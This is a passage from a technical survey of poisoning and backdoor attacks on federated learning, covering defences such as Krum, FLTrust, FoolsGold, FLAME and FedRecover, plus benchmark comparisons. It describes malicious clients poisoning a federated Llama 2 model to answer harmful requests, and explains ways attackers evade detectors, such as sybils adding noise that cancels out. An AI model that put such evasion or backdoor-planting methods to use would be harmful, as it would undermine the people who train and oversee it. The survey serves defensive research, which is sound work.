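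Ye and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 100 rounds. Three of the ten clients were malicious, and the server sampled three clients per round. The server then repaired the model by training it for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which paired harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones. The examples came from existing datasets, from another language model, or from the damaged model itself, which was given a safety reminder with each harmful request.

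The table gives results for one combination of honest and malicious data. Two automatic checks measured how often the model answered harmful requests safely. One looked for set phrases, and the other was a language model trained to judge safety. Helpfulness is scored out of 10.

| Method | Safe by phrase check | Safe by model judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no attack | 83% | 66% | 4.19 |
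| Mean | 50% | 26% | 4.14 |
| Median | 49% | 24% | 3.88 |
| Trimmed mean | 46% | 26% | 4.20 |
| Krum | 55% | 28% | 4.16 |
| Mean, repaired with existing data | 69% | 44% | 4.11 |
| Mean, repaired with another model's data | 77% | 84% | 4.23 |
| Mean, repaired with its own data | 63% | 73% | 3.73 |

The older defences gave little protection. According to the paper's summary, they gained at most 4 percentage points, but the full results include gains of 5 points on the model judge and 15 on the phrase check, still well short of full protection. Ye and colleagues suggest that training on a detailed answer to a harmful request changes the model in much the same way as training on a detailed answer to an ordinary one. The honest and malicious updates did not form separate groups, and in one test Krum excluded two honest clients.

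The test conditions were also very unfavourable to aggregation rules. With three updates per round, Krum's original proof doesn't hold if even one client is malicious, and malicious clients would have been the majority in about 18% of rounds. However, Krum also did badly with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, raising the model judge's score from 9% to 14%, compared with 82% after repair.

The repaired model scored higher than the unattacked model (84% against 66%), so some of the gain came from extra safety training rather than from undoing the attack. The repair also worked because the server knew which behaviour to correct. If the model complied with harmful requests only when they contained a secret phrase, training it on 1,000 examples without that phrase might not fix it.

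### Predictions that a few clients cannot change

A certified defence comes with a proof that malicious clients cannot change a particular prediction, as long as they stay within a stated limit. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) obtains such a proof by training many models, each on a small random group of clients, and combining their predictions by vote. A malicious client can corrupt only the models whose groups include it.

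Suppose there are n clients, f of them malicious, and k clients in each group. The share of possible groups without any malicious client is

c = C(n − f, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. In the worst case, every corrupted model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. The prediction is therefore safe if

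p₁ − p₂ > 2 · (1 − c)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of models that would vote for the winner and the runner-up without an attack. With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and groups of ten, c is about 0.82, so the gap must exceed 37 percentage points. A vote of 70% to 20% is safe, but 60% to 30% is not.

The guarantee covers anything the malicious clients might send, and it requires no clean data, stored updates or list of attackers. It also applies to backdoors. For example, if models trained without an attack would correctly classify a stop sign with a sticker on it by a wide enough margin, the malicious clients cannot change the result.

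Cao and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with 1,000 clients. Training a model for every possible group would be impossible, so they trained 500 models and allowed for sampling error, giving guarantees that hold with 99.9% confidence. With 20 malicious clients, certified accuracy was 88%, meaning that at least 88% of test images would get the right label whatever those clients did. Certified accuracy fell to zero at 61 malicious clients. Larger groups made the models more accurate when there was no attack, but certified accuracy fell faster as the number of malicious clients increased.

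*FLCert* (2022), a follow-up, explains more loosely why the vote is safe, stating that most of the models are trained on honest clients when most clients are honest. This is true only if attackers are rare enough for the size of the groups. If 20% of clients are malicious and each group has ten members, only about 11% of the models have no malicious client. Small consortia have a similar problem. Ten hospitals that trained a model for each of their 45 possible pairs could certify predictions against at most two malicious members.

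*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains one shared model instead of hundreds. After each round except the last, the server shortens the model's parameter vector if its length exceeds a limit, then adds random noise. When training ends, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, which vote on each input. A small change to the parameters barely affects the votes, so it cannot change the result when the margin is large.

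This guarantee covers only backdoors below a certain size, where size means how much the attacker alters each training example. If f identical attackers strike in the same round, the largest size covered is

σ · √(−ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)) / (f · a · L · √(2D))

σ is the noise added in that round, and p₁ and p₂ are bounds on the two highest vote shares. L measures how much a change in the data can affect a training step. D shrinks as honest training continues after the attack. Each attacker's strength, a, is the product of its weight in the average, the factor by which it scales up its update, its number of local steps, its learning rate and the share of its examples that carry the trigger.

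Doubling either the number of attackers or the scaling factor halves the size of the backdoor that the proof covers. The server can only guess most of these values. The proof also assumes a convex loss, attackers that act in only one round, and malicious updates that come from training on altered examples, none of which the voting ensemble requires.

Xie and colleagues tested CRFL on a simple linear classifier, which meets the convexity requirement. In the digit test, one of 20 clients was malicious and scaled up its update tenfold. The trigger had a size of 0.1, which is a tenth of the change from turning one black pixel white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. More noise extended the guarantee to larger backdoors but lowered accuracy. Replacing the mean with RFA extended the guarantee considerably, because RFA gave the attacker very little weight. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses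 for Federated Learning* (2023) found that enough noise to block a newer backdoor attack cut the model's accuracy by nearly half.

### Rebuilding the model without the attackers

Once an operator has identified the malicious clients, the most thorough repair is to exclude them and retrain from scratch, which could take thousands of rounds when the clients are phones. A faster approach is to subtract the attackers' past updates from the finished model. In the earlier five-client example, the mean was −3.2, and the malicious update of −20 contributed −4 to it. Removing that contribution leaves 0.8. Only four clients remain, so multiplying by 5/4 gives the honest mean of 1.0.

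Subtracting attackers' updates is exact for only one round. In the next round, the honest clients start from a poisoned model, so their updates partly counteract the attack. If the server later removes only the attackers' updates, these corrections remain and distort the model. *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for models that classify road conditions, still uses subtraction and notes that the leftover error is smaller when the server catches attackers early.

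The server can also repair the damage that subtraction causes. *Federated Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes a method based on distillation, in which the server trains the reduced model to match the old poisoned model's outputs on unlabelled data. A backdoor should mostly not carry over, because the data don't contain its trigger. After an untargeted attack, however, the old model's outputs on ordinary inputs are wrong too, so copying them would bring back the attack's damage.

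A newer method, from *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026), averages the attackers' recent updates to estimate the direction they pushed the model. Using a small dataset, the server turns this estimate into a correction, subtracts it and fine-tunes the model.

Attackers can also exploit the removal process. *BadFU* (2025) describes a malicious client that trains on backdoor examples and on camouflage examples that keep the backdoor dormant. The client later submits a legitimate request to the server to remove some of its data, and the removal activates the backdoor.

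Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, deal with the pushback by replaying the training without the attackers. The server starts a new model and estimates what each remaining client would have sent in each round:

estimated update = stored update + H · (new model − old model)

The stored update and the old model come from the same round of the original training, and H describes how the client's update changes when the model changes. Suppose a client pushes a single parameter towards 1 by sending 1 minus the parameter's current value. In the original round, the parameter was 4 in the poisoned model, so the client sent −3. If the parameter is 2 in the new model and H is −1, the estimate is −3 + (−1) · (2 − 4) = −1, which is exactly what the client would send.

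In a neural network, H is far too large to compute, so the server approximates its effect from a few rounds of real training by the clients. Because estimation errors can build up, the server requests real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate looks unusually large. Replaying the stored updates without any correction produced models that were barely better than random guessing.

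The main test of FedRecover by its designers used handwritten digits, 100 clients and 2,000 rounds of training. When 40 of the clients were malicious and the server combined updates with the trimmed mean, a backdoor worked 100% of the time. FedRecover and complete retraining both reduced this to 1%, and both resulting models misclassified 7% of ordinary images, but FedRecover required 88% less work from the clients. Cao and colleagues also proved that FedRecover's model stays close to the retrained one, but only if the loss is strongly convex, the server uses the plain mean and every attacker has been identified.

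FedRecover's designers also compared it with fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data at the server. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean examples to do as well as FedRecover, and it did much worse when those examples had a different mix of digits from the clients' data. FedRecover needs no clean data, but it can't be used with plain secure aggregation because it stores each client's individual updates.

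Attackers missed by the detector FedRecover relies on can still interfere, but only in the rounds that use real updates. In tests with an untargeted attack, FedRecover matched complete retraining even when the detector's list of attackers contained errors, except when updates were aggregated with the plain mean and the detector had missed at least 40% of the attackers.

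## Detection of malicious clients and its designers' experiments

Detection defences try to provide the list of malicious clients that FedRecover needs. The server looks for signs of malice, such as an update that lies far from the others or is too similar to another client's. Honest clients sometimes show the same signs, so every detector depends on an assumption about how honest clients behave. Most detectors also need access to individual updates, which plain secure aggregation hides.

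### Distance from the majority

Auror, which Shen, Tople and Saxena introduced in 2016, assumes that honest clients resemble each other and attackers are the odd ones out. It works in three steps:

1. For each parameter, the server splits the clients' values into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each value in the group with the nearer average.
2. If the two averages are farther apart than a threshold, the server treats the parameter as informative and marks the smaller group as suspicious.
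3. The server removes any client that is in the smaller group for most of the informative parameters.

If the clients send the updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20, k-means splits them into two groups with averages of 1.0 and −20. The gap between the averages exceeds the threshold, so Auror removes the fifth client. The threshold is necessary because k-means always produces two groups, even when every client is honest.

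An attacker can avoid this by changing many parameters slightly, so that none of them looks odd. DnC (short for "divide and conquer"), which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced in 2021, looks at many parameters together. The server picks a random subset of the parameters, finds the direction v in which the updates vary most, and gives each client the score

sᵢ = ((Δᵢ − mean update) · v)²

When attackers all shift their updates in the same direction, they spread the set of updates along that direction, so they tend to get the highest scores. In the five-client example, the malicious update scores about 282 and the honest ones about 18. The server removes the highest-scoring clients, repeats this with other random subsets, and averages the updates of the clients it never removed. It needs an estimate of f to decide how many clients to remove.

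An update's distance from the others is a poor sign of malice when an honest client has unusual data. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) gave pictures of Southwest Airlines planes to ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly, and to one attacker, who labelled them as trucks. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Krum is an aggregation rule, so this result is not a false positive rate, but a detector based on distance could easily flag honest clients for the same reason.

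### Too much similarity

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, made the opposite assumption. They were concerned with sybils, which are fake clients that one attacker controls. Sybils share a goal, so their updates should be more alike than those of honest clients, whose data differ. Their defence, FoolsGold, adds up each client's past updates into a total Sᵢ and compares the totals by cosine similarity:

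similarity(i, j) = (Sᵢ · Sⱼ) / (‖Sᵢ‖ · ‖Sⱼ‖)

This is 1 when two totals point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Each client's initial weight is

αᵢ = 1 − (its highest similarity to any other client)

FoolsGold then makes two corrections. An honest client may resemble a sybil, so the server reduces the honest client's similarity score if the sybil matches another client more closely. For example, if an honest client's closest match is a sybil at 0.5, and that sybil matches another sybil at 0.99, the honest client's score falls to 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.99 ≈ 0.25. The server also rescales the weights and pushes them towards 0 or 1. Without this step, 990 sybils with a weight of 0.01 each would have almost as much influence as ten honest clients.

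Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit. Without a defence, two sybils with mislabelled data made the model classify 96% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold largely prevented this attack even with 990 sybils. In another test, on both digits and photographs of faces, an attack with five sybils succeeded less than 1% of the time however much the clients' data overlapped.

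FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker because it detects attackers by the similarity between their updates. Combining it with Multi-Krum, configured for one attacker, stopped a lone attacker and five sybils at the same time. In a test on network traffic, FoolsGold also penalised an honest client because the client's updates resembled the attacker's.

Sybils can hide their similarity by adding noise that cancels out when their updates are summed. Suppose two sybils both want to send (1, 0). If they send (1, 5) and (1, −5) instead, their cosine similarity is −0.92, but the sum is still (2, 0). Fung and colleagues countered this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's predictions, since noise in those would interfere with the attack. The noise no longer hid the sybils when the server compared fewer than 10% of the parameters, but at around 1%, honest clients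 began to look like sybils too.

Fung and colleagues found that an attacker could defeat FoolsGold by sending poisoned updates only when its sybils' update histories looked different enough. With a strict limit on similarity, however, the attacker needed at least ten sybils for each honest client that held the targeted class.

### The same updates, opposite verdicts

Auror's assumption and FoolsGold's can't both be right about the same group of clients. Suppose five clients send these updates in the first round of training, for a model with two parameters:

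| Client | Update | Auror | FoolsGold's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | Keep | 0 |
| B | (1, 0.1) | Keep | 0 |
| C | (1, −0.1) | Keep | 0 |
| D | (−1, 1) | Remove | 1 |
| E | (−1, −1) | Remove | 1 |

With a threshold of 1.5, Auror uses only the first parameter, where the two groups average 1 and −1. D and E are the smaller group, so Auror removes them. DnC would remove them too if it were set for two attackers.

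A, B and C each have a similarity of at least 0.995 to another client, so FoolsGold reduces their weights to zero. D and E have a similarity of 0 to each other and point away from A, B and C, so both keep their full weight. Averaging the updates that Auror keeps raises the first parameter by 1, while averaging those that FoolsGold keeps lowers it by 1.

Either result could be right. A, B and C could be hospitals with similar patients, and D and E two unrelated attackers. Or A, B and C could be one attacker's fake accounts, and D and E honest clients with unusual data. The updates are the same in both cases, so a better algorithm for comparing them would not show which case is true. The server needs other information, such as whether each account belongs to a real organisation or what an honest update should look like.

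Fung and colleagues also found that Multi-Krum did especially badly when honest clients' data differed and the sybils' updates were close together, because it removed honest clients. FoolsGold may therefore suit a system where anyone can create accounts, while Auror's assumption is more plausible for a few verified organisations with similar data.

### Disagreement with a trusted reference

A server with clean data can test what each update does to the model. Fang and colleagues proposed two such rules in 2020, one based on the error rate and one on the loss. For each client, the server calculates

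impact = (loss with every update) − (loss without this client's update)

and removes the clients with the highest impact. The error-based rule does the same with the share of wrong predictions. In the original five-client example, suppose the parameter starts at 0 and the loss is its squared distance from 1. The loss is 17.6 with all five updates and 0 without the −20, so the malicious client's impact is 17.6. Removing an honest 1.0 instead would raise the loss to 27.6, which gives that client an impact of −9.9.

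These rules are unlikely to catch a backdoor if none of the clean examples contains its trigger. They can also miss attackers who work together, because removing one of them may change the loss very little. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), co-written by one of the rules' designers, Fang, reports that removing updates in this way was ineffective in many cases.

FLTrust uses the clean data differently. The server trains on its root dataset to produce its own update, Δ₀, and scores each client by

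trustᵢ = max(0, cosine similarity of Δᵢ and Δ₀)

It then rescales every update to the length of Δ₀ and averages them, weighted by trust. In the table above, if the server update were (1, 0), it would score A, B and C at about 1 and exclude D and E. If the server update were (−1, 0), it would score D and E at 0.71 and exclude the rest.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious and 100 root examples. The server combined updates from all clients every round. They configured Krum and the trimmed mean with the exact number of malicious clients, which favoured those rules, although, unlike FLTrust, neither had any clean data. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with moderately non-IID data. The attacks on accuracy include one designed against FLTrust.

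| Method | Error with no attack | Error under the worst untargeted attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| Krum | 54% | 90% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 72% | 96% |
| Median | 25% | 82% | 96% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 20% | 2% |

Across all six datasets, untargeted attacks never raised FLTrust's error more than 4 percentage points above the error of mean aggregation with no attack. FLTrust's error also stayed near that no-attack baseline under an attack designed to defeat it, with at least 40% of clients malicious, and on some datasets 60%.

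Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on handwritten digits with parts of the method removed one at a time. When they let trust scores go below zero, the error was 28% without an attack and at least 90% under every attack. When they left out the rescaling, scaled-up malicious updates raised the error to 94%. A model trained only on the root dataset had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust, so the clients still contributed a great deal.

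FLTrust's main weakness is its root dataset. Cao and colleagues tried root datasets in which one class was overrepresented. On CIFAR-10, the attack designed for FLTrust raised the error to 27% when that class made up 40% of the root examples, and to 68% when it made up 60%. At 80%, the error was 90% even with no attack, because the server was comparing honest clients' updates with a skewed reference.

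FLTrust also has a convergence proof that holds for any number of malicious clients. It assumes a strongly convex loss, one training step per round, and root data from the same distribution as every client's data. The error bound grows roughly with √(d/n), where d is the number of model parameters and n is the number of root examples. For a model with a million parameters and 100 root examples, that factor is 100, so the proof guarantees very little for neural networks.

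Newer methods are designed to make the reference easier to obtain or more informative. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that existing detectors often flag honest clients, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together. Its method, SafeFL, generates a synthetic dataset for the server to use as a reference.

*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a small clean dataset with synthetic examples and checks whether each client's model treats groups such as men and women differently. An attacker can make a model less fair by changing the recorded gender in its training data, even if overall accuracy barely changes. The server accepts an update only if its combined score for accuracy and fairness is high enough.

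### Inconsistency over time

*FLDetector* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares each client with its own past. An honest client trains on the same data every round, so its next update should follow from its last one and the change in the shared model. Khan and colleagues give the prediction as

predicted update = previous update + H · (current model − previous model)

This is almost the same formula as FedRecover's, and H again describes how updates change when the model changes.

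In FLDetector, a client's suspicion score is the distance between its predicted and actual updates, averaged over several recent rounds. *FedSECA* (2024) used ten rounds when it included FLDetector as a comparison. The server tests whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups and removes the one with the higher scores.

In the FedRecover example, H is −1 and the honest client sent −3 when the parameter was 4. If the parameter is now 3, the formula predicts −2, which is what the client sends. If an attacker sent −20 last round and sends 15 now, the formula predicts −19, which is off by 34.

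However, a malicious client's updates can also be consistent. A client whose false data favour −10 would send −14 and then −13, and the formula would predict the −13 perfectly. FLDetector is meant for model poisoning, where an attacker may invent a new update each round. Clients that only train on wrong labels might be much harder to catch this way.

FLDetector also uses the same H for every client, although clients with different data may respond differently to the same change in the model. Cao and colleagues found that a shared H was ineffective in FedRecover and could leave the recovered model little better than random guessing. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) estimates a separate H for each client, which might reduce false alarms on non-IID data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify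 attackers accurately on such data.

Past updates can also help distinguish attackers from honest clients with poor data. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) calls these honest clients unreliable and identifies them using short and long histories of their updates. A clinic with a bad scanner, for instance, might look malicious but have the only examples of a rare disease.

### Traces in the model's structure and outputs

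DeepSight, introduced in 2022, looks for signs of what a client trained on. A classifier's last layer usually has one output neuron for each class, and training mostly changes the neurons for the classes in the data. For each output neuron i, the server adds up the sizes of the changes to its parameters, Eᵢ, and calculates its share:

Cᵢ = Eᵢ² / Σⱼ Eⱼ²

DeepSight then counts the neurons whose share is large enough, which in a ten-class model means at least a tenth of the largest share. A client with balanced data might have a count of ten. If an attacker's data cover only two classes, two neurons might change by 10 each and the other eight by 1 each. Those two have shares of 48% each and the others have less than 0.5% each, so the attacker's count is two. DeepSight labels a client suspicious if its count is no more than half the median count.

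The honest clients in the FoolsGold test, who each held data for a single digit, could also get low counts, so DeepSight doesn't remove a client for its count alone. It groups similar models, partly by feeding them random inputs and comparing their outputs with the shared model's, and removes a whole group if at least a third of its members are suspicious. It then clips the remaining updates.

An attacker can raise its count by training on ordinary examples as well as poisoned ones. It already has good reason to do this, since Wang and colleagues found that a mixture produced stronger backdoors than poisoned examples alone.

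A model's mistakes can also help identify attackers after training. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* traces an input that the finished model misclassifies back to the clients responsible. On CIFAR-10, its method had a false positive rate of 0% under every attack tested. A simpler version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged more than 10% of honest clients (at least eight). The method can only be used after an attack has succeeded at least once and someone has noticed the mistake.

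### FLAME

FLAME, which is also from 2022, combines clustering, clipping and noise. In each round, the server:

1. measures the angle between every pair of updates and looks for a group of similar ones that contains more than half the clients;
2. discards every update outside that group;
3. shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median length, S, of all the updates it received;
4. averages them and adds random noise with standard deviation λ · S to each parameter.

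FLAME's clustering by angle can miss a scaled-up update because scaling doesn't change its direction, but clipping removes most of the extra length. Clipping also reduces how much noise the server needs to add to disrupt any remaining backdoor. In the example with clients A to E, FLAME would keep A, B and C, as Auror does, so it would fail if those three were fake accounts.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* says that FLAME can detect attackers only when they are numerous, but this doesn't follow from FLAME's design, since even a single update that points away from the majority falls outside the majority group. Non-IID data may be a bigger problem for FLAME, because honest clients with unusual data can also fall outside that group.

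### EnCAgg and GShield

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who behave honestly in some rounds, so that the number of malicious updates keeps changing. It assumes that the server already knows at least two honest clients. The server reduces each update to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the updates vary most. It then clusters updates that lie close together and uses the known honest clients to decide which cluster to trust.

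The server uses the distances between the known honest clients' updates to set how close two updates must be to be grouped together. A chain of malicious updates, each near the next, could still connect an attacker to the honest group, so the server also limits how far any accepted update may be from a known honest one. A small neural network then generates artificial points around the edge of the group, which help to reconnect honest updates that the clustering left out.

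Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and three attacks. In each round, every malicious client chose whether to attack. The table shows each method's accuracy under the attack that damaged it most. FLGuardian is another clustering defence.

| Method | No attack | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82% | 37% | 6% |
| Krum | 73% | 71% | 11% |
| FLTrust | 81% | 53% | 19% |
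| FLGuardian | 81% | 80% | 9% |
| EnCAgg | 82% | 81% | 80% |

FLTrust did far worse here than in its designers' tests, even though the share of attackers was half as large. Cao and colleagues had not tested it against any of these three attacks, two of which keep malicious updates close enough to honest ones to look normal. The low error rates they reported may therefore be due as much to their choice of attacks as to the defence.

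EnCAgg's strong results with 60% of clients malicious depend on the server knowing some honest clients. Only eight of the 20 clients were honest in that test, and Zhang and colleagues allow the server to know up to half of the honest clients. None of the seven rival methods trains only on those known clients, which would have been a useful comparison. The artificial points added little in a test on news recommendations with 10% of clients malicious. Removing them lowered performance by only about 0.1 percentage points, while skipping the reduction to two numbers lowered it by 0.7 points.

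Reducing updates to two dimensions also lets attackers hide changes in the directions the server doesn't check. If a model has a million parameters, a malicious update can match an honest one in the two checked directions and differ in the 999,998 others. Zhang and colleagues built this attack, and EnCAgg still reached 95% accuracy with 60% of clients malicious, compared with at most 76% for competing defences. The attacker has to limit the size of the hidden change because the server checks the directions in which updates vary most, and a large change would make its direction one of them.

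*GShield* learns what normal updates look like instead of relying on known honest clients. It assumes that nobody attacks during the first 5 to 15 rounds. In each of those rounds, the server compares the clients' last-layer updates by cosine similarity, splits the clients into two groups and keeps the denser one. It records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarity scores in that group. In later rounds, it accepts a client only if

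|similarity score − μ| / σ ≤ z

where z is a cut-off. If μ is 0.6, σ is 0.1 and z is 2, the server accepts scores from 0.4 to 0.8. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, GShield can reject a client for being too similar to others as well as for being too different. This partly avoids the choice between Auror's assumption and FoolsGold's, provided the early rounds really are free of attackers.

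GShield's designers tested it on non-IID data with 50 clients, half of which took part in each round. The attackers relabelled examples of one class as another. The table shows the share of examples from the targeted class that the model classified correctly when 25% of clients were malicious. The best rival is whichever of Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and FLAME scored highest.

| Data | GShield, 5 safe rounds | Best rival | GShield, 15 safe rounds | Best rival |
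|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic (CIC-Darknet2020) | 77% | 0.2% | 62% | 2% |
| Network traffic (CSE-CIC-IDS2018) | 84% | 60% | 91% | 58% |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 92% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 98% | 87% | 88% | 87% |

GShield's advantage was very large on one dataset and small on the clothing dataset. The improvement of 43% to 65% for the targeted class in the paper's summary comes from a single setting, with 5% of clients malicious and five safe rounds. It is listed in the text under CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but the figures match the results for CIC-Darknet2020.

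The safe rounds are also a strong assumption. The 15 safe rounds made up 30% of the 50 rounds of training on images. An attacker who joined at the start could distort the baseline that the server uses for the rest of training. Honest updates may also change as the model improves, which would make the early baseline less accurate.

GShield's and EnCAgg's designers report neither false positive nor false negative rates. They measure how well the finished model performs, which shows whether the defence worked but not how many honest clients it excluded. A model could score well on average even if the server rejected the same honest client, such as a small hospital, every round.

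### How hard it is to find a backdoor

The methods above mostly look for malicious clients during training. An operator might instead inspect the finished model for backdoors, but Wang and colleagues proved that detecting them is computationally hard in general, even for a defender who knows the right answer for every input.

Wang and colleagues consider a defender who must decide whether a trained network gives the right answer for every input whose values lie between 0 and 1. They prove that this problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network whose neurons output zero when their input is negative. NP-hard means that a fast method for every case could also be used to solve many famous problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

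The proof starts with 3-SAT, a puzzle about whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions. Wang and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a network that differs from g on some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast, reliable backdoor checker could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

This worst-case result rules out a fast method that works on every possible network, unless the hard problems turn out to be easy. It does not rule out a fast method that finds most of the backdoors attackers actually use. The result also defines a backdoor as any disagreement between f and g, which includes ordinary mistakes. Every real image classifier makes some mistakes, so a real model would nearly always count as having a backdoor. An operator needs to know which mistakes an attacker planted, and this definition does not distinguish them from ordinary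 ones.

Wang and colleagues describe backdoors on very rare inputs, using two networks that differ only in a tiny region of the input space. Outside that region, nothing in the networks' outputs indicates where it is, so a search that follows the output's gradient will almost certainly miss it.

Their published proof sketch mistakenly places the backdoor on inputs whose average value is at least one half, which is true of half of all random inputs. Raising the threshold to three quarters fixes this by reducing the share to at most e^(−n/8), where n here is the number of values in the input. For a digit image with 784 pixels, that is less than one in 10⁴².

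This result assumes uniformly random inputs, which look like television static when they are images. A stop sign with a sticker is extremely rare among such images but not on a road, and a defender can search for triggers that an attacker could plausibly use. The result is more worrying for natural but uncommon inputs, such as the Southwest planes, because the attacker doesn't need to add a visible trigger and a defender may not think to test them.

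Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, if small changes to a model's inputs can fool it, a small change to its parameters can create a backdoor. This matters for detection during training because a small change is easier to hide among honest updates. But the proof only applies to networks with a layer that has at least as many neurons as there are examples in the combined clean and backdoor data. Few networks trained on large datasets have a layer that wide.

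Despite these results, a defence can limit the harm of a backdoor it can't find, as the voting ensemble of Cao, Jia and Gong does.

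## Independent benchmarks and repeat tests

Most of the results in the last three sections come from the designers of the defences, who also chose the datasets, the attacks and the competing defences. A benchmark puts many defences through the same tests, ideally run by people with no defence of their own to promote. Such benchmarks came late, and *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* noted in 2022 that most earlier surveys included no experiments, so readers could not compare defences on equal terms.

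### Seventeen defences, fifteen attacks

The broadest comparison is FLPoison, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built for their 2025 study. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with two training algorithms and both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Clients take a single step per round in one algorithm and train for longer in the other, as in federated averaging. Every client takes part in every round. Eight of the attacks are untargeted, and the other seven are targeted, mostly backdoors.

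The table averages the published results over both datasets and both algorithms. Without an attack, the defences reached about 86% accuracy with IID data and 80% with non-IID data.

| Defence | Family | Accuracy, untargeted attacks, IID | Same, non-IID | Success of targeted attacks, IID | Same, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | 67% | 53% | 71% | 64% |
| Krum | Aggregation rule | 70% | 48% | 12% | 26% |
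| Multi-Krum | Aggregation rule | 69% | 53% | 12% | 29% |
| Bulyan | Aggregation rule | 68% | 51% | 12% | 27% |
| Trimmed mean | Aggregation rule | 69% | 52% | 73% | 58% |
| Median | Aggregation rule | 80% | 61% | 46% | 51% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | Aggregation rule | 71% | 56% | 63% | 51% |
| Bucketing, then Krum | Preprocessing | 48% | 31% | 75% | 69% |
| CRFL | Model-based | 65% | 56% | 76% | 63% |
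| DnC | Detection | 86% | 67% | 31% | 40% |
| FLAME | Detection | 83% | 61% | 13% | 27% |
| FLTrust | Detection | 84% | 80% | 34% | 31% |

Under untargeted attacks with IID data, the best detection defences, DnC, FLTrust and FLAME, lost little or no accuracy, and the median did almost as well. With non-IID data, only FLTrust remained effective. DnC, FLAME and the median each dropped by about 20 percentage points, and the harder data alone would explain about six of those points. The other aggregation rules barely helped even with IID data, and with non-IID data Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean scored slightly below the undefended mean.

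FLTrust had an advantage here that few operators could count on. Its root dataset came from the same distribution as the clients' data.

The ranking changes for targeted attacks. Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, which were nearly useless against untargeted attacks, blocked backdoors as well as FLAME did, while FLTrust let through about a third of the attacker's inputs. With IID data, the trimmed mean and CRFL did no better than the mean. Norm clipping cut the attack success rate by only two or three points; the table omits it because one of its results is missing. It did better against untargeted attacks, where Zhang and colleagues found that it matched DnC on non-IID data, at around 66% accuracy.

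Targeted attacks succeeded against Krum about twice as often with non-IID data as with IID data, and nearly all of that increase came from MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the success rate stayed at about 10%, but the model trained with Krum classified only 45% of ordinary images correctly with one training algorithm and 55% with the other, compared with 55% and 70% for the mean.

Bucketing did far worse in FLPoison than in its designers' tests. Krum with bucketing was less accurate than Krum alone in all eight settings with untargeted attacks, possibly because contaminated buckets pushed the malicious share of its inputs beyond what Krum can tolerate.

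Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients on MNIST from 10% to 48%. Under untargeted attacks, accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but only by about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. Under targeted attacks, however, FLAME kept the attack success rate lowest, and FLTrust and DnC deteriorated the most.

### What a ranking can and cannot establish

FLPoison tests every defence with the same data, models and attackers, so it can show that one defence did better than another under those conditions. It can also show that a defence can fail, which takes only one successful attack. It can't show that the best performer is safe, because a defence that withstands fifteen attacks could still fail against a sixteenth.

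A defence deserves credit for surviving an attack only if the attack works properly. One of the subtler untargeted attacks cut average accuracy from 95% to 58% on MNIST, but only from 71% to 70% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues think the attack's strength setting was too small for CIFAR-10. The attack therefore did not test defences much on that dataset. Two of the crudest attacks, sending random noise and reversing the direction of an update, did more damage on CIFAR-10 than most of the sophisticated ones.

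Poor settings can also hurt a defence. FoolsGold produced no results on CIFAR-10 because the settings it came with made the program fail. Zhang and colleagues followed the original papers' settings as closely as they could, which is fair but may penalise defences that need more tuning.

Averages can also hide a serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. If one targeted attack always worked and the other six never did, the average success rate would be 14%, about the same as FLAME's with IID data.

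### Backdoors planted slowly or all at once

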